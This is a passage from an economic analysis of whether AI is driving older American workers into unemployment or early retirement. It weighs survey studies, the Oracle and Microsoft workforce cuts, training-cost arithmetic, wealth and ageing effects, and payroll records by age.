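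One would expect this if some workers had become discouraged, but it is weak evidence that AI discouraged them. Many people outside the labour force have no recorded occupation, so Ahn and Carollo estimated their exposure and adoption from people with similar education and other characteristics. The figures also cover all ages, and some of the decline may date from the pandemic.

For others, a failed search ends in retirement. Munnell and colleagues found that people who lost a job and did not find another were much more likely to retire earlier than planned. They used data on 3,941 people from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, between 1992 and 2012. About two in three of those who lost a job did not find another (8.3% of the sample, compared with 4.3% who did).

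Because most people never experienced such a job loss, it explained only a small part of early retirement. Munnell and colleagues estimated that without it, 34.7% of people would have retired early, instead of 37%. Poor health explained about twice as much, and all the shocks they examined, including family and financial ones, together explained about a quarter of early retirements. Their data end a decade before ChatGPT, so job loss could now explain a larger share if AI is making it more common or new jobs harder to find.

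Sanzenbacher's study follows people for only a year, so it would miss anyone who gave up looking for work and retired after that. Such retirements could explain why he found little or no change in retirement despite the headlines about early retirement, but nobody has yet shown that they have increased.

### The Oracle layoffs

Oracle, the business software company, is the clearest recent example of a large employer linking job cuts to AI. It began a round of mass layoffs in late March 2026. By 31 May it had 141,000 employees, down from 162,000 a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). In its annual filing to regulators, Oracle said that its use of AI had led to "reductions to our workforce" and might lead to more. Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such documents, so this is better evidence than a remark by an executive. However, the statement gives no figure for how many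 jobs AI had replaced.

Oracle also needed money because it had spent $55.7 billion on data centres during the year, and its spending exceeded the cash its business generated by $23.7 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle lays off 21,000 employees in just 12 months* notes several reports that the layoffs were mainly a way to move money into AI infrastructure, and The Stack's *Oracle slashes tens of thousands of jobs* describes the balance between the two motives as contested. Some former employees said they had trained AI systems to do their work before losing their jobs, while others said the company's AI tools produced poor results and created more work. AI contributed to the layoffs under either explanation, but it did not take over the workers' tasks if Oracle cut their jobs to fund infrastructure. An exposure score measures how well AI can perform an occupation's tasks, so it is a poor guide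 to which jobs a company will cut to pay for data centres.

Less is known about the ages of the people who left. In a survey of 272 laid-off employees, organised by former staff and a worker advocacy group, 62% were over 40 and 22% had been at Oracle for more than 15 years. Many suspected that the company had selected older, better-paid staff, partly because it could then cancel shares they had not yet received. Oracle has not confirmed this. The respondents may not be typical, and "over 40" includes many people decades from retirement. Showing that Oracle singled out older workers would require the ages of those it kept as well as those it dismissed.

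The layoffs also have little bearing on the Boston College result. ThePrint reports that about 12,000 of the roughly 30,000 people laid off were in India, and the survey covers only the United States. The cuts began at the end of March 2026 and Sanzenbacher's last interviews were in April, so very few of the people laid off could have appeared in his data. Oracle's layoffs show that a company can cut experienced staff while citing AI, but not how often this happens to people over 55.

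### How much of the evidence concerns people over 55

Most of the evidence for displacement covers workers of all ages, and studies that separate age groups have generally found job losses among the young. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that employment in more exposed occupations had fallen only for younger workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records and likewise found no comparable gap for experienced workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

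Ahn and Carollo's figures provide some support for this objection. Between 2012–2019 and 2023–2026, the share of unemployed people aged 55 and over fell by about 3 percentage points in the group most exposed to AI, while the share aged 25 to 54 rose by 5 points. If AI had hit older workers hardest, their share should have risen. In the least exposed group, their share rose by 1.3 points.

Unemployment in the most exposed occupations has risen since late 2022, so the number of older people looking for work could have grown even as their share shrank, if the number of younger ones grew faster. The comparison also starts in 2012, when the United States was still recovering from a deep recession, whereas the figures for permanent job losers start in 2022 and stop at age 64. Both results could therefore be correct. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to compare the monthly job-finding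 rate of people over 55 in exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT, but neither result includes that rate.

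## The view that older workers are retiring to avoid learning AI

Slow hiring can explain why Ruth, the accountant, is still looking for work, but not why other people give up jobs they could have kept. Some older workers say they left because AI changes their job so much that they would have to relearn much of it, which they don't think is worth doing for a few more years of work. Sanzenbacher gave AARP the same explanation, saying that people were leaving because they did not want to learn "this whole new thing". His data do not record anyone's reasons for leaving, so the evidence for this view has to come from elsewhere.

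### Three people who left

The Wall Street Journal's April 2026 article, which Kanebridge News reprinted, describes three people who retired partly because of AI. One of them, Luke Michel, 68, planned website content for the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. He had enjoyed learning desktop publishing in the 1980s, and later the internet, alongside his colleagues. When the institute offered early retirement to some staff in 2025, he left a couple of years sooner than he had intended. He said that learning a new vocabulary and a new set of skills "wasn't worth it". He doesn't object to the technology itself, and is learning Spanish with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

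Terry Grimm retired in May 2025, at 65, after 40 years in IT. A larger company had just bought the firm where he was a senior software consultant, and he had to learn the new owner's AI and other tools. He was working 40 hours a week and spending another 20 on training and study.

Jennifer Kerns, 60, left her job in March 2026 as a programme manager at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. GitHub had begun asking staff to rate their own use of AI on a scale of 1 to 5. Kerns disliked that companies train AI on artists' work without paying them. Rogelberg (2026), in *More tech workers are retiring early*, quotes her as saying that she could have learned to use AI and was not afraid of losing her job to it, but "It offends me". Her reason for leaving differs from Michel's, since easier training would not have changed her mind.

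All three also had other reasons to retire, so AI may have affected when they left more than whether they did. Michel had his employer's offer, and Grimm thought he had probably saved enough. Kerns was already planning to retire. Nearly all the managers above her had left within a couple of years, her children had finished college, and some of her company shares had vested. She told the Journal that it would have been more prudent to stay until she was closer to qualifying for Medicare. Robert Laura, who co-founded an association of retirement coaches, said in the same article that people tend to leave when two or three parts of their working life change at once.

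These accounts show that the motive exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because reporters went looking for people who had it. Craig Copeland of the Employee Benefit Research Institute told Rogelberg that people usually retire early because of poor health, a relative who needs care, or changes at work. He thinks changes at work have become more important in the technology industry. In an AARP survey of 5,000 people aged 50 and over in the summer of 2025, a quarter of those who planned to retire sooner than expected mentioned stress and burnout. AI could be adding to that stress, but so could many other things.

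### Why training pays less at 63 than at 40

Economists would explain Michel's decision by comparing the cost of training, which comes immediately, with benefits that arrive over the years of work that remain:

net gain = yearly benefit × years of work left − cost of training

Suppose learning to work with AI takes 200 hours, or ten weeks at Grimm's pace, and a worker values each hour at $40, so the training costs $8,000. Suppose also that the training raises the worker's pay by $2,000 a year, and that everyone retires at 65.

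| | Worker aged 40 | Worker aged 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work left | 25 | 2 |
| Total benefit | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of training | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Net gain | $42,000 | −$4,000 |

On these figures, training pays off for anyone who expects to keep working for more than four years. Even when discounted by 3% a year, because money received later is worth less, the 40-year-old's benefits total about $35,000, more than four times the cost.

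The result depends heavily on how hard AI is to learn. Nayak and colleagues describe generative AI as having low barriers to adoption. If learning it took only 20 hours, the cost would be $800, and even the 63-year-old would gain $3,200. The result also depends on how long the skill stays useful. If new tools made it obsolete after three years, the 40-year-old would get back only $6,000 of the $8,000. Age therefore matters most for skills that are slow to learn and stay useful for a long time, which may be truer of a reorganised way of working than of using a chatbot.

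Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis made this argument about computers in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (2021). They add that the cost of training may rise with age, because older workers' skills are further from those that younger people learned at school or in their first jobs. Employers, too, have fewer years to benefit from training a 63-year-old, so they may offer less of it. A worker who seems unwilling to learn may never have had much help.

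So far, the calculation explains only why a 63-year-old would not bother with AI. She could go on working as before unless her employer required her to use it, or made the job unpleasant for people who didn't. If she has to learn AI to keep her job, she must weigh the $8,000 against what she would gain from two more years of work. Suppose she earns $80,000 a year and values a year of retirement at $77,000. She would gain only $3,000 a year by working, or $6,000 over two years, which is less than $8,000, so she retires. A colleague of the same age and salary, but with few savings, might value a year of retirement at $40,000. He would gain $80,000 by staying two more years, so he would learn to use AI.

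An AI requirement should therefore mostly affect people who were close to retiring anyway and could afford to, bringing their retirement forward by only a year or two. Michel and Grimm fit this description well.

### AI use and attitudes by age

Older workers use AI less than younger ones. In the study that AARP cites, the share of workers aged 50 to 64 who used it at work was about 12 points lower than the share among those aged 30 to 49, and well below the nearly 30% among those aged 18 to 29. The Journal reports that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found a similar difference in ChatGPT use. Use may be higher among older senior staff. Sanzenbacher cites a survey of higher-ranking decision-makers in which 42% of those aged 55 and over used generative AI, though this was still well below the rate among younger decision-makers.

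Alexander Bick, one of the economists behind the first set of figures, told AARP that older workers use AI less because the return is smaller, not because they lack technological literacy or willingness to learn. He said that even highly educated older workers are slower to adopt new technologies. His explanation is reasonable for someone six months from retirement, but works less well for a 52-year-old with 13 years of work left, who in the example above would receive $26,000 for an $8,000 investment. Unless learning AI costs much more than that, something else must be keeping people in their early fifties from using it. Their employers may not have offered training, or they may be good enough at their jobs without it.

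Older workers have mixed views of AI. In survey results that AARP published in May 2026, 24% of workers aged 50 and over considered AI a threat to their line of work and 19% an opportunity. Asked to look five years ahead, 30% saw it mainly as a threat and 31% as both, according to Generations, a journal of the American Society on Aging. They mostly fear losing work to AI, not the effort of learning it. In AARP's 2025 research, the threat that a majority of older adults identified was that AI would replace or displace workers. Someone who retires because of that fear is trying to leave before a layoff, which is closer to displacement than to a dislike of training.

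Many older workers also appear to be choosing to learn new technology skills. Research by AARP and LinkedIn found that people aged 50 and over were catching up with younger groups in these skills.

### What happened when computers arrived

The best evidence that a new technology can drive people into early retirement comes from the spread of computers. In a 2022 paper in *Labour Economics*, Hudomiet and Willis studied the United States from 1984 to 2017. They used the CPS, which occasionally asked people whether they used a computer at work.

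Hudomiet and Willis first estimated a "knowledge gap", which is how much less workers aged 50 to 69 used computers than workers aged 40 to 49 with the same occupation, education, sex and ethnicity. If 60% of the younger secretaries in a group used computers and 50% of the older ones did, the gap would be 0.1. They interpreted the gap as the probability that an older worker could not use a computer in a job where it would be useful. This assumes that everyone under 50 learned when they needed to, which is unlikely to be strictly true, but the gap still measures how far older workers had fallen behind.

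They then linked interviews a year apart, as Sanzenbacher later did, to find out whether older people stopped working more often when the gap in their kind of job was wide. One version of the analysis compared each group of workers with itself in other years. Another also compared them with people in their forties in the same occupation and year. If demand for typists fell, for example, typists of all ages would suffer, and the comparison with younger typists would help avoid mistaking this for an effect of older typists' lack of computer skills. The Boston College study has no such younger comparison group.

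A gap of 0.1 was common in skilled occupations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8%. It also made full-time workers about 0.6 percentage points more likely to move to a part-time job. Among people who worked all year, it reduced pay by about 2.5% in the versions of the analysis with younger comparison groups. The lower pay suggests that employers came to value these workers less, so even people who chose to retire may have been choosing between early retirement and a worse job.

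Hudomiet and Willis found much the same in the Health and Retirement Study. People in their late fifties who faced a wider gap expected to retire earlier and did so. A gap of 0.1 was associated with about 0.8 fewer years of work before 65, though this estimate is imprecise.

The effect on leaving the labour force was more than twice as large for women as for men, and was particularly large for office and administrative staff, who may have had little say in whether they used computers. Computer programmers never had a knowledge gap, because they all used computers even in the 1980s. But programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so the occupations that older workers left because of computers are a poor guide to those they might leave because of AI.

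The gap eventually closed. Among graduates, it was widest in the 1980s and early 1990s and had disappeared by the mid-2010s. According to NBER's summary of the research, *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), the differences in retirement began to fade after 2000. Some older workers learned to use computers, and people who had used them for most of their careers gradually replaced those who had not. This could happen faster with AI because today's 60-year-olds already work on computers, but it will not help people who retire before then.

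### Microsoft's retirement offer

Some employers pay older staff to leave, which makes it harder to tell whether people are retiring by choice. In April 2026, Microsoft announced its first voluntary retirement programme. It was open to US employees below the most senior grades whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. A 48-year-old with 22 years at the company qualified, despite being too young to be classified as retired in the CPS.

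About 8,750 people, or 7% of Microsoft's US workforce, were eligible. GeekWire reported that the company was offering a lump sum of eight to 39 weeks' basic pay, up to five years of health cover with the first year free, and at least six more months of share vesting. The health cover would have helped people like Kerns, who are several years too young for Medicare. Employees had 30 days to decide, and those who accepted left on 1 July, according to ArcaMax.

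More than 30% of eligible Microsoft employees accepted the company's voluntary exit offer, according to *The latest in our company transformation*, a 6 July message to staff from chief people officer Amy Coleman that also announced about 4,800 job cuts. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) puts the number of retirements at around 3,000 and cites a report that they reduced the number of layoffs. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, had told the Journal in April that employers have a motive for such offers, because the more people retire, the fewer workers they have to dismiss.

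The offer was voluntary, but Microsoft had laid off more than 15,000 people the year before, and staff could reasonably expect more cuts. Suppose an employee wanted to work for another two years. If her job was safe, she would earn 104 weeks' pay by refusing the offer of 39 weeks' pay. If she thought she had an even chance of losing her job almost immediately, she could expect only 52 weeks' pay on average by refusing (ignoring any severance), and she would have to work for it. She might well accept and describe herself as retired, although she would have stayed if she had felt secure. In AARP's *Worried You're Being Pushed Out of Your Job?*, nearly a quarter of workers aged 50 and over reported a similar worry, saying they felt they were being pushed out.

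It is also unclear how much AI had to do with the departures. Coleman wrote that AI was automating some tasks but not replacing the 4,800 roles, and that everyone needed to keep learning. Fortune (2026) described the retirement offer as part of technology companies' efforts to cut costs while investing heavily in AI. An employee with no objection to using AI might therefore have left because her employer needed money for data centres.

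In GeekWire's *Choosing their own moment*, employees who accepted the offer gave reasons that included timing, finances and fatigue with the pace of change. Several did not plan to stop working. The group's plans included retirement, start-ups, conservation work, a return to the trades and a doctorate.

In October, Microsoft made a second, broader offer to about 60,000 employees in four countries. Under the published conditions, eligibility depends on grade and country, not age, and some parts of the company are not participating. *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft said its aim was to put "the right talent in the right places", not to reduce headcount. People who accept will leave on 31 December. Neither offer could have affected the Boston College results, because Sanzenbacher's last interviews took place in April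 2026.

### Why the retirement estimate barely moved

Michel, Grimm and Kerns would presumably all tell a CPS interviewer that they had retired. If many people in exposed jobs had done the same, retirement should have risen with exposure after ChatGPT's launch, but Sanzenbacher estimates a change of only 0.02 points. That small estimate is the main evidence against the view that AI is causing a wave of early retirement, and it fits poorly with his own remark to AARP.

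A further difficulty with the comparison is that computers led older people to leave the labour force and had almost no effect on unemployment, whereas the clearest change since ChatGPT is a rise in unemployment. However, Hudomiet and Willis counted everyone who left the labour force, whether or not they called themselves retired. The closest equivalent in the Boston College study is a rise of 0.28 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

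Workers aged 50 to 64 are about 12 percentage points less likely to use AI than those aged 30 to 49. If this gap affected them as the gap in computer use affected an earlier generation, an additional 1.2% to 1.7% of them would leave the labour force each year, by a rough calculation. Sanzenbacher's estimates, scaled up to compare a worker of average AI exposure with one who has none, are about 0.8 points for leaving the labour force and 0.06 points for retirement. The top of the range for retirement is about 1.2 points. The comparison is loose because the 12-point gap is measured across the whole workforce rather than within occupations, but it suggests that AI had not caused retirements on the scale that computers did.

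A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice, because the retirement estimate is imprecise and anyone who postponed retirement would offset an early departure.

The study's data may also be too early to show an effect. Its first interviews after ChatGPT's launch took place in December 2022, when few employers expected anyone to use AI, and it groups all the interviews since then into one period. Michel and Grimm left in 2025 and Kerns in 2026. If the pressure to use AI only became serious in those years, an average that starts in 2023 would dilute its effect. Separate estimates for each year would show whether retirements had begun to rise by the end of the period.

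Defenders of this view can also argue that some people who leave because of AI do not consider themselves retired. Laura told Rogelberg that people usually retire several times, leaving their main career and then finding other work they enjoy, which Nayak and colleagues call "bridge employment". People who had found such work by the final interview cannot account for the rise in exits, but those who had resigned and were still looking for a job without AI could account for some of the rise in unemployment. The evidence so far is against this, since Ahn and Carollo found that older people from exposed jobs made up a growing share of those who had permanently lost a job.

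Finally, a one-year comparison can miss people who retire only after a period of unemployment. Displacement would usually explain these retirements, but reluctance to learn AI could still play a part. Suppose Ruth were 63, and the accounting jobs she found after her layoff all required experience with AI. She would face the same $8,000 cost as the worker in the earlier example, without knowing whether the training would get her a job. If she then stopped looking, both her layoff and her reluctance to retrain would have contributed to her retirement.

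## The view that wealth, ageing and the pandemic explain the exits

Many economists who study why older Americans leave work hardly mention AI. They point to an ageing population, to people who retired during the pandemic and stayed retired, and to higher share and house prices that have made retirement easier to afford.

The evidence for this view starts with the labor force participation rate of people aged 55 and over. According to the Wall Street Journal article excerpted by The Dangerous Economist, the rate rose for decades and then stayed around 40% in the 2010s. By July 2026 it was 36.9%. FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026), a data series on a site run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 37.2% in August, 36.9% in September and 37.2% in October. Monthly changes this small are mostly noise, but the decline since the 2010s is much larger.

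The participation rate among people over 55 has fallen more steeply than the number in the labour force. In July the rate was 1.2 points lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 3%, while Scheid reports that the number of older workers had fallen by about 350,000, or roughly 1%. The rest of the fall in the rate reflects growth in the over-55 population, most of whom are 65 or older.

### How ageing lowers the rate

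People in their late fifties are far more likely to work than people in their seventies, so the share of people aged 55 and over who work depends on the group's age mix. The example below uses a town with 1,000 residents aged 55 and over, where 66% of those under 65 and 19% of those aged 65 and over are in the labour force. Both percentages stay constant.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 55–64 | 400 | 380 |
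| In the labour force (66%) | 264 | 251 |
| Residents aged 65 and over | 600 | 620 |
| In the labour force (19%) | 114 | 118 |
| Participation rate, 55 and over | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The rate falls by almost a point, although people of any given age are as likely to work as before.

These figures are close to the real ones. Alexander Bick's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) gives participation rates for June 2026 of 66.2% for people aged 55 to 64 and 19.0% for those aged 65 and over. His data imply that people aged 65 and over grew from 60.4% to 61.6% of all over-55s between December 2025 and June 2026. That change alone would have lowered the over-55 participation rate from 37.9% to 37.3%. The actual rate in June was 37.1%, so this shift in ages accounts for about three-quarters of the fall.

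Most of the rapid ageing in the data came from a statistical revision in January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights the answers to the Current Population Survey so that the sample matches the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex and race, and it updates those estimates once a year. Its *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) describes an update with unusually large effects, which added women aged 65 and over and removed men aged 25 to 54. The update lowered the participation rate for all adults by 0.4 percentage points and left the unemployment rate unchanged. Bick calculates that it raised the share of adults aged 65 and over by 0.62 points in one month, when ageing normally adds about half a point in a year.

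The Bureau does not revise earlier months, so the published series drops in January even though no extra people left work then. If the new population estimates are right, participation was already lower in 2025 than the official figures showed.

The same break affects news reports about the labour force as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million people over the previous year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, used an experimental series that applies the new population estimates to earlier months and found that the labour force had grown by 337,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* explains that the series assumes the change in the population's make-up applied evenly back to April 2020.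 The Bureau has not produced a version for separate age groups, so there is no official corrected figure for the over-55s.

### How much of the decline is a change in behaviour

Economists separate ageing from behaviour with a calculation called a shift-share decomposition:

change in overall rate = Σ (average share × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in share)

Σ means the sum over all age groups, and each "share" is a group's share of the population. The part with changing rates measures changes in behaviour among people of the same age, while the part with changing shares measures the population getting older or younger.

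The research group Employ America broke down the fall of about 0.80 percentage points in labour force participation among all adults between July 2025 and July 2026. It attributed 0.55 points to the age mix, including the January revision, and another 0.11 to lower participation among people aged 65 and over.

Bick examined a similar fall, of 0.82 points, between December 2025 and June 2026, and separated the revision from ordinary ageing by comparing January's jump with the previous year's trend. The revision accounted for 43% of the fall, ageing for 16%, and changes within age groups for 41%. Nearly all of the change within age groups came in June, when participation dropped sharply among people aged 25 to 54 and 55 to 64. Bick treats the drop among those aged 55 to 64 cautiously, because monthly figures for this group often move that much. Participation among people aged 65 and over rose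 slightly over the six months, which doesn't fit well with the view that a wave of retirements caused the decline.

Over longer periods, the pandemic matters more. In *The Aftermath of the Pandemic Retirement Boom* (November 2025), the Atlanta Fed economists Fang, Mohnen and Lee analysed the 2.9-point fall in participation among over-55s between December 2019 and May 2025. They divided older Americans into 312 groups by sex, age, race and education. For each group, they estimated how participation between 1995 and 2019 varied with time, the state of the labour market and the Social Security rules on claiming early or late. They then extended those patterns to 2025 as though the pandemic had not happened, and combined the groups, weighting each by its actual size.

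Fang and colleagues estimate that 43% of the fall would have happened anyway, mainly because the over-55 population was getting older. They attribute the other 57%, or 1.65 points (about 1.7 million people), to changes in retirement since the pandemic.

| Analysis | Population and period | Fall (points) | Population mix | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employ America | All adults, July 2025 to July 2026 | 0.80 | 69% | 31% |
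| St. Louis Fed | All adults, December 2025 to June 2026 | 0.82 | 59% | 41% |
| Fang and colleagues | Aged 55 and over, December 2019 to May 2025 | 2.9 | 43% | 57% |

The Atlanta Fed's method comes from *The Great Retirement Boom* (Montes, Smith and Dajon, 2022). The paper found that more than half of the pandemic-era rise in the retired share of the population came from "excess retirements", which earlier patterns did not predict. People may have retired because they feared infection at work, lost their jobs, or received government payments that helped them stop working.

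An excess calculated in this way includes every change from the old patterns, whatever the cause. The Atlanta Fed's 57% could include people who retired because their shares had risen or even because of AI. The figure also depends on what participation would have been without the pandemic. Participation among people aged 65 and over had been rising for two decades, but the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Will the Average Retirement Age Keep Rising?* argues that the forces that led older people to work more may be exhausted. If the rise was going to end anyway, the pandemic explains less of the shortfall.

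Fang and colleagues also found that the fall in participation among over-55s came entirely from people aged 65 and over, through their growing numbers and lower participation. That group's participation dropped in the pandemic and has been flat since. People aged 55 to 64 make up about two-thirds of the older labour force, so if AI had been driving large numbers of older people out of the labour force by May 2025, participation in this group should probably have fallen too.

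### Rising share and house prices

Richer people tend to work less, which economists call a wealth effect. Suppose Martin wants $1 million before he retires, has $800,000 invested and saves $30,000 a year. If his investments grow by 5% a year, he will reach his target in three years. If they instead grow by 35% over two years, he will reach it before the two years are up.

*Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (Fanzeres, 2026) quotes Bank of America economists who link the recent retirements to a rise of this size in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that Adam Shapiro, a vice president at the San Francisco Fed, also suspects that record share prices are partly responsible, though he calls this a "hunch". Ma also quotes Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, who accepts that some people have retired because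 they became wealthier but doubts that this can explain such a large decline in the labour supply.

The best-known estimate comes from the pandemic. In *Pandemic Labor Force Participation and Net Worth Fluctuations*, Faria-e-Castro and Jordan-Wood (2023) combined a 2019 survey of what Americans owned with actual returns on shares, housing and bonds to estimate how much each person's wealth had changed. They then applied an earlier estimate of how such changes affect labour force participation. After inflation, shares had returned more than 35% in two years, about twice the historical average, and housing almost 20%. They calculated that these gains explained more than 80% of the excess retirements among over-55s in 2020 and 2021, or close to half if only people aged 55 to 70 responded.

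Faria-e-Castro and Jordan-Wood took their estimate of how retirement responds to wealth from earlier research, and their result depends on it. They did not observe whether the people whose wealth rose were the ones who retired. Their explanation also fits 2022 less well, because asset prices fell that year but older people did not return to work in large numbers.

Later work gives wealth a smaller role. Birinci, Faria-e-Castro and See (2026), in *Expectations on Wealth Returns*, cite an estimate that asset returns explained only a fifth of excess retirements in 2022 and 2023. In their model, people retire sooner if they expect high returns to be temporary, but keep working to invest more if they expect them to last. The related paper *Dissecting the Great Retirement Boom* (2024) found that most of the additional retirees had low incomes, and that job losses and government payments mattered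 more than wealth.

Jack Favilukis and Gen Li provide more direct evidence by comparing places with different house-price growth. Places with faster growth had lower labour force participation, but only among homeowners around retirement age, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did the Covid housing boom induce the Great Resignation?* (2023). If house prices grew by 10% more than expected, participation among 65-year-old owners fell from 44.8% to 43.9%. Renters in areas with rapidly rising prices became more likely to keep working, according to UBC Sauder, the business school where Favilukis works. A local slump would presumably have affected renters too, so the difference between owners and renters is good evidence that housing wealth itself led some owners to retire earlier.

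The evidence on shares is mixed. Faria-e-Castro and Jordan-Wood cite research finding that people who gained from the bull market of the 1990s retired earlier, and that people whose shares fell in the 2007–08 crisis postponed retirement. But *Bulls, Bears, and Retirement Behavior* compared older people who had more money in the stock market with those who had less, through a boom and bust, and found no evidence that the market drove overall retirement trends. Few older households owned enough shares to affect those trends. Share ownership may be more widespread now, but the gains will still have gone mostly to people who were already well off.

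### Retiring instead of searching

Shapiro's other explanation is that employers are hiring so few people that older workers retire instead of looking for a job. The hiring rate, the number of people hired in a month as a share of employment, was below 4% when he wrote in August. Ma also describes a San Francisco Fed report that found unemployed people had become less likely to find work since January 2023, and that the decline was especially large for graduates.

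Past behaviour supports this. In *Macroeconomic Determinants of Retirement Timing*, Gorodnichenko, Song and Stolyarov used earnings histories of white American men from 1960 to 2010 and found that more of them moved into full or partial retirement when unemployment rose. Their sample leaves out most of today's older workers. Unemployment was also only 4.0% in November 2026, so the parallel is with weak hiring rather than a recession.

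Wealth may determine who can leave work early. Fox Business' *Older homeowners more likely than renters to exit the workforce* reports a study by Brian Asquith, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, in which older graduates who lost a job were twice as likely to leave the workforce if they owned their home. Owners may have had enough money to retire, but they may also have been less willing to move for work.

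If weak hiring were pushing many people out of the labour force, one might expect the number of people outside it who want a job to rise. Employ America notes that this number has not risen, and Fanzeres reports that these people account for only a small part of the growth since January in the total number outside the labour force. However, someone who gives up looking for work and settles into retirement may stop telling interviewers that they want a job.

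### Whether these causes fit the Boston College result

The explanations above account for most of the fall in older people's participation in the workforce. But Sanzenbacher compared jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. If one more worker in every hundred had left every occupation each year, the gap in exit rates between programmers and painters would have stayed the same. A general decline should therefore not produce the result by itself, provided the model controls for changes that affected everyone.

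Ageing is a particularly weak explanation. The study accounts for each worker's age, and the January revision changed how many people each respondent represents but not the respondents' answers. Neither ageing nor the revision explains why unemployment would rise in exposed jobs.

The result could, in principle, explain part of the fall in participation. Sanzenbacher's estimate implies that about 0.8 more workers per 100 leave the labour force each year at average exposure than at no exposure. Among 37.7 million older people in the labour force, that would be about 300,000 a year, enough to lower the over-55 participation rate by 0.3 percentage points. Fang and colleagues project a decline of about the same size each year until 2030, mostly from ageing. But Sanzenbacher's estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and some of the extra leavers would soon have left anyway. Participation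 among people aged 55 to 64 was also stable up to May 2025, which suggests that the true effect is smaller.

The pandemic could distort the comparison in either direction. Most people who retired in 2020 or 2021 had no job by 2023, so they do not appear among the later exits. Miskanic, Petrosky-Nadeau and Zhao (2024), in *To Retire or Keep Working after a Pandemic?*, found that the people missing from the labour force were mainly those without a degree, and that retirement in this group was still increasing. People without a degree are more likely to have held jobs less exposed to AI. If they continued to leave in larger numbers after ChatGPT's launch, the Boston College study would understate the relative rise in exits from exposed jobs.

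On the other hand, some of the study's "before" interviews date from 2021 and 2022. If less exposed workers were leaving unusually often then and later returned to normal, exposed workers would seem to have become more likely to leave by comparison, even if their own behaviour had not changed. This could explain only a limited part of the result, since those interviews cover 11 of the 73 months in the earlier period. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much they affect the result.

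Wealth is a more serious alternative explanation, because workers exposed to AI are better paid and so probably gained more from rising share and house prices. Sanzenbacher controls for weekly earnings, but people on the same pay can have very different savings, and the listed controls do not include personal wealth.

But wealth should mostly lead people to retire, and the estimate for retirement barely moved. Even if wealth had a moderate effect on retirement that the estimate doesn't show, that would not explain the rise in unemployment. Savings might let people turn down poor offers and search for longer, which would add to unemployment, but only if they were already out of work and looking.

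Shapiro's point about hiring makes the rise in unemployment harder to dismiss. Suppose two accountants lose their jobs. Ruth keeps applying for work and counts as unemployed. Her colleague looks at his retirement account and decides not to apply, so he isn't counted. If exposed workers are wealthier, more of them can do as he did. Rising wealth would then keep some of the job losses in exposed occupations out of the unemployment figures, and Sanzenbacher's estimate for unemployment would be too low.

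## The view that experience protects older workers from AI

Some economists expect AI to lengthen careers. They argue that AI can replace much of what a new graduate knows but little of what people learn over decades in a job, so experienced workers should become more valuable. Their main evidence comes from payroll records, which show that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind among people in their early twenties but not among people over 50.

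### Payroll records by age

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later with data up to June 2026. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month, at firms with records for every month since January 2021. They ranked occupations by language-model ratings that the Boston College study also used in its exposure scores, then divided the occupations into five groups.

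Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. By the end, young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

The table below compares employment growth in the most and least exposed groups over the same period, at firms with records back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

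| Age | Growth in most exposed group minus growth in least exposed (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11.3 to 1.7 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7.3 to 4.5 |
| 35–40 | 0.1 | −6.0 to 6.2 |
| 41–49 | 3.1 | −3.2 to 9.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −6.6 to 4.8 |

Among people over 50, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. This is still true when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for interest rates, education and remote work, but the adjusted estimates are all slightly negative. The lowest is −2.9 points.

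The result for young people is less certain than the 19% figure suggests. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap in the table, to about 9 points. In a large national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records, though the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether firms had adopted generative AI, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). If something other than AI is holding young people back, the fact that older workers have done better is not evidence that experience protects them from AI.

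### Codified and practical knowledge

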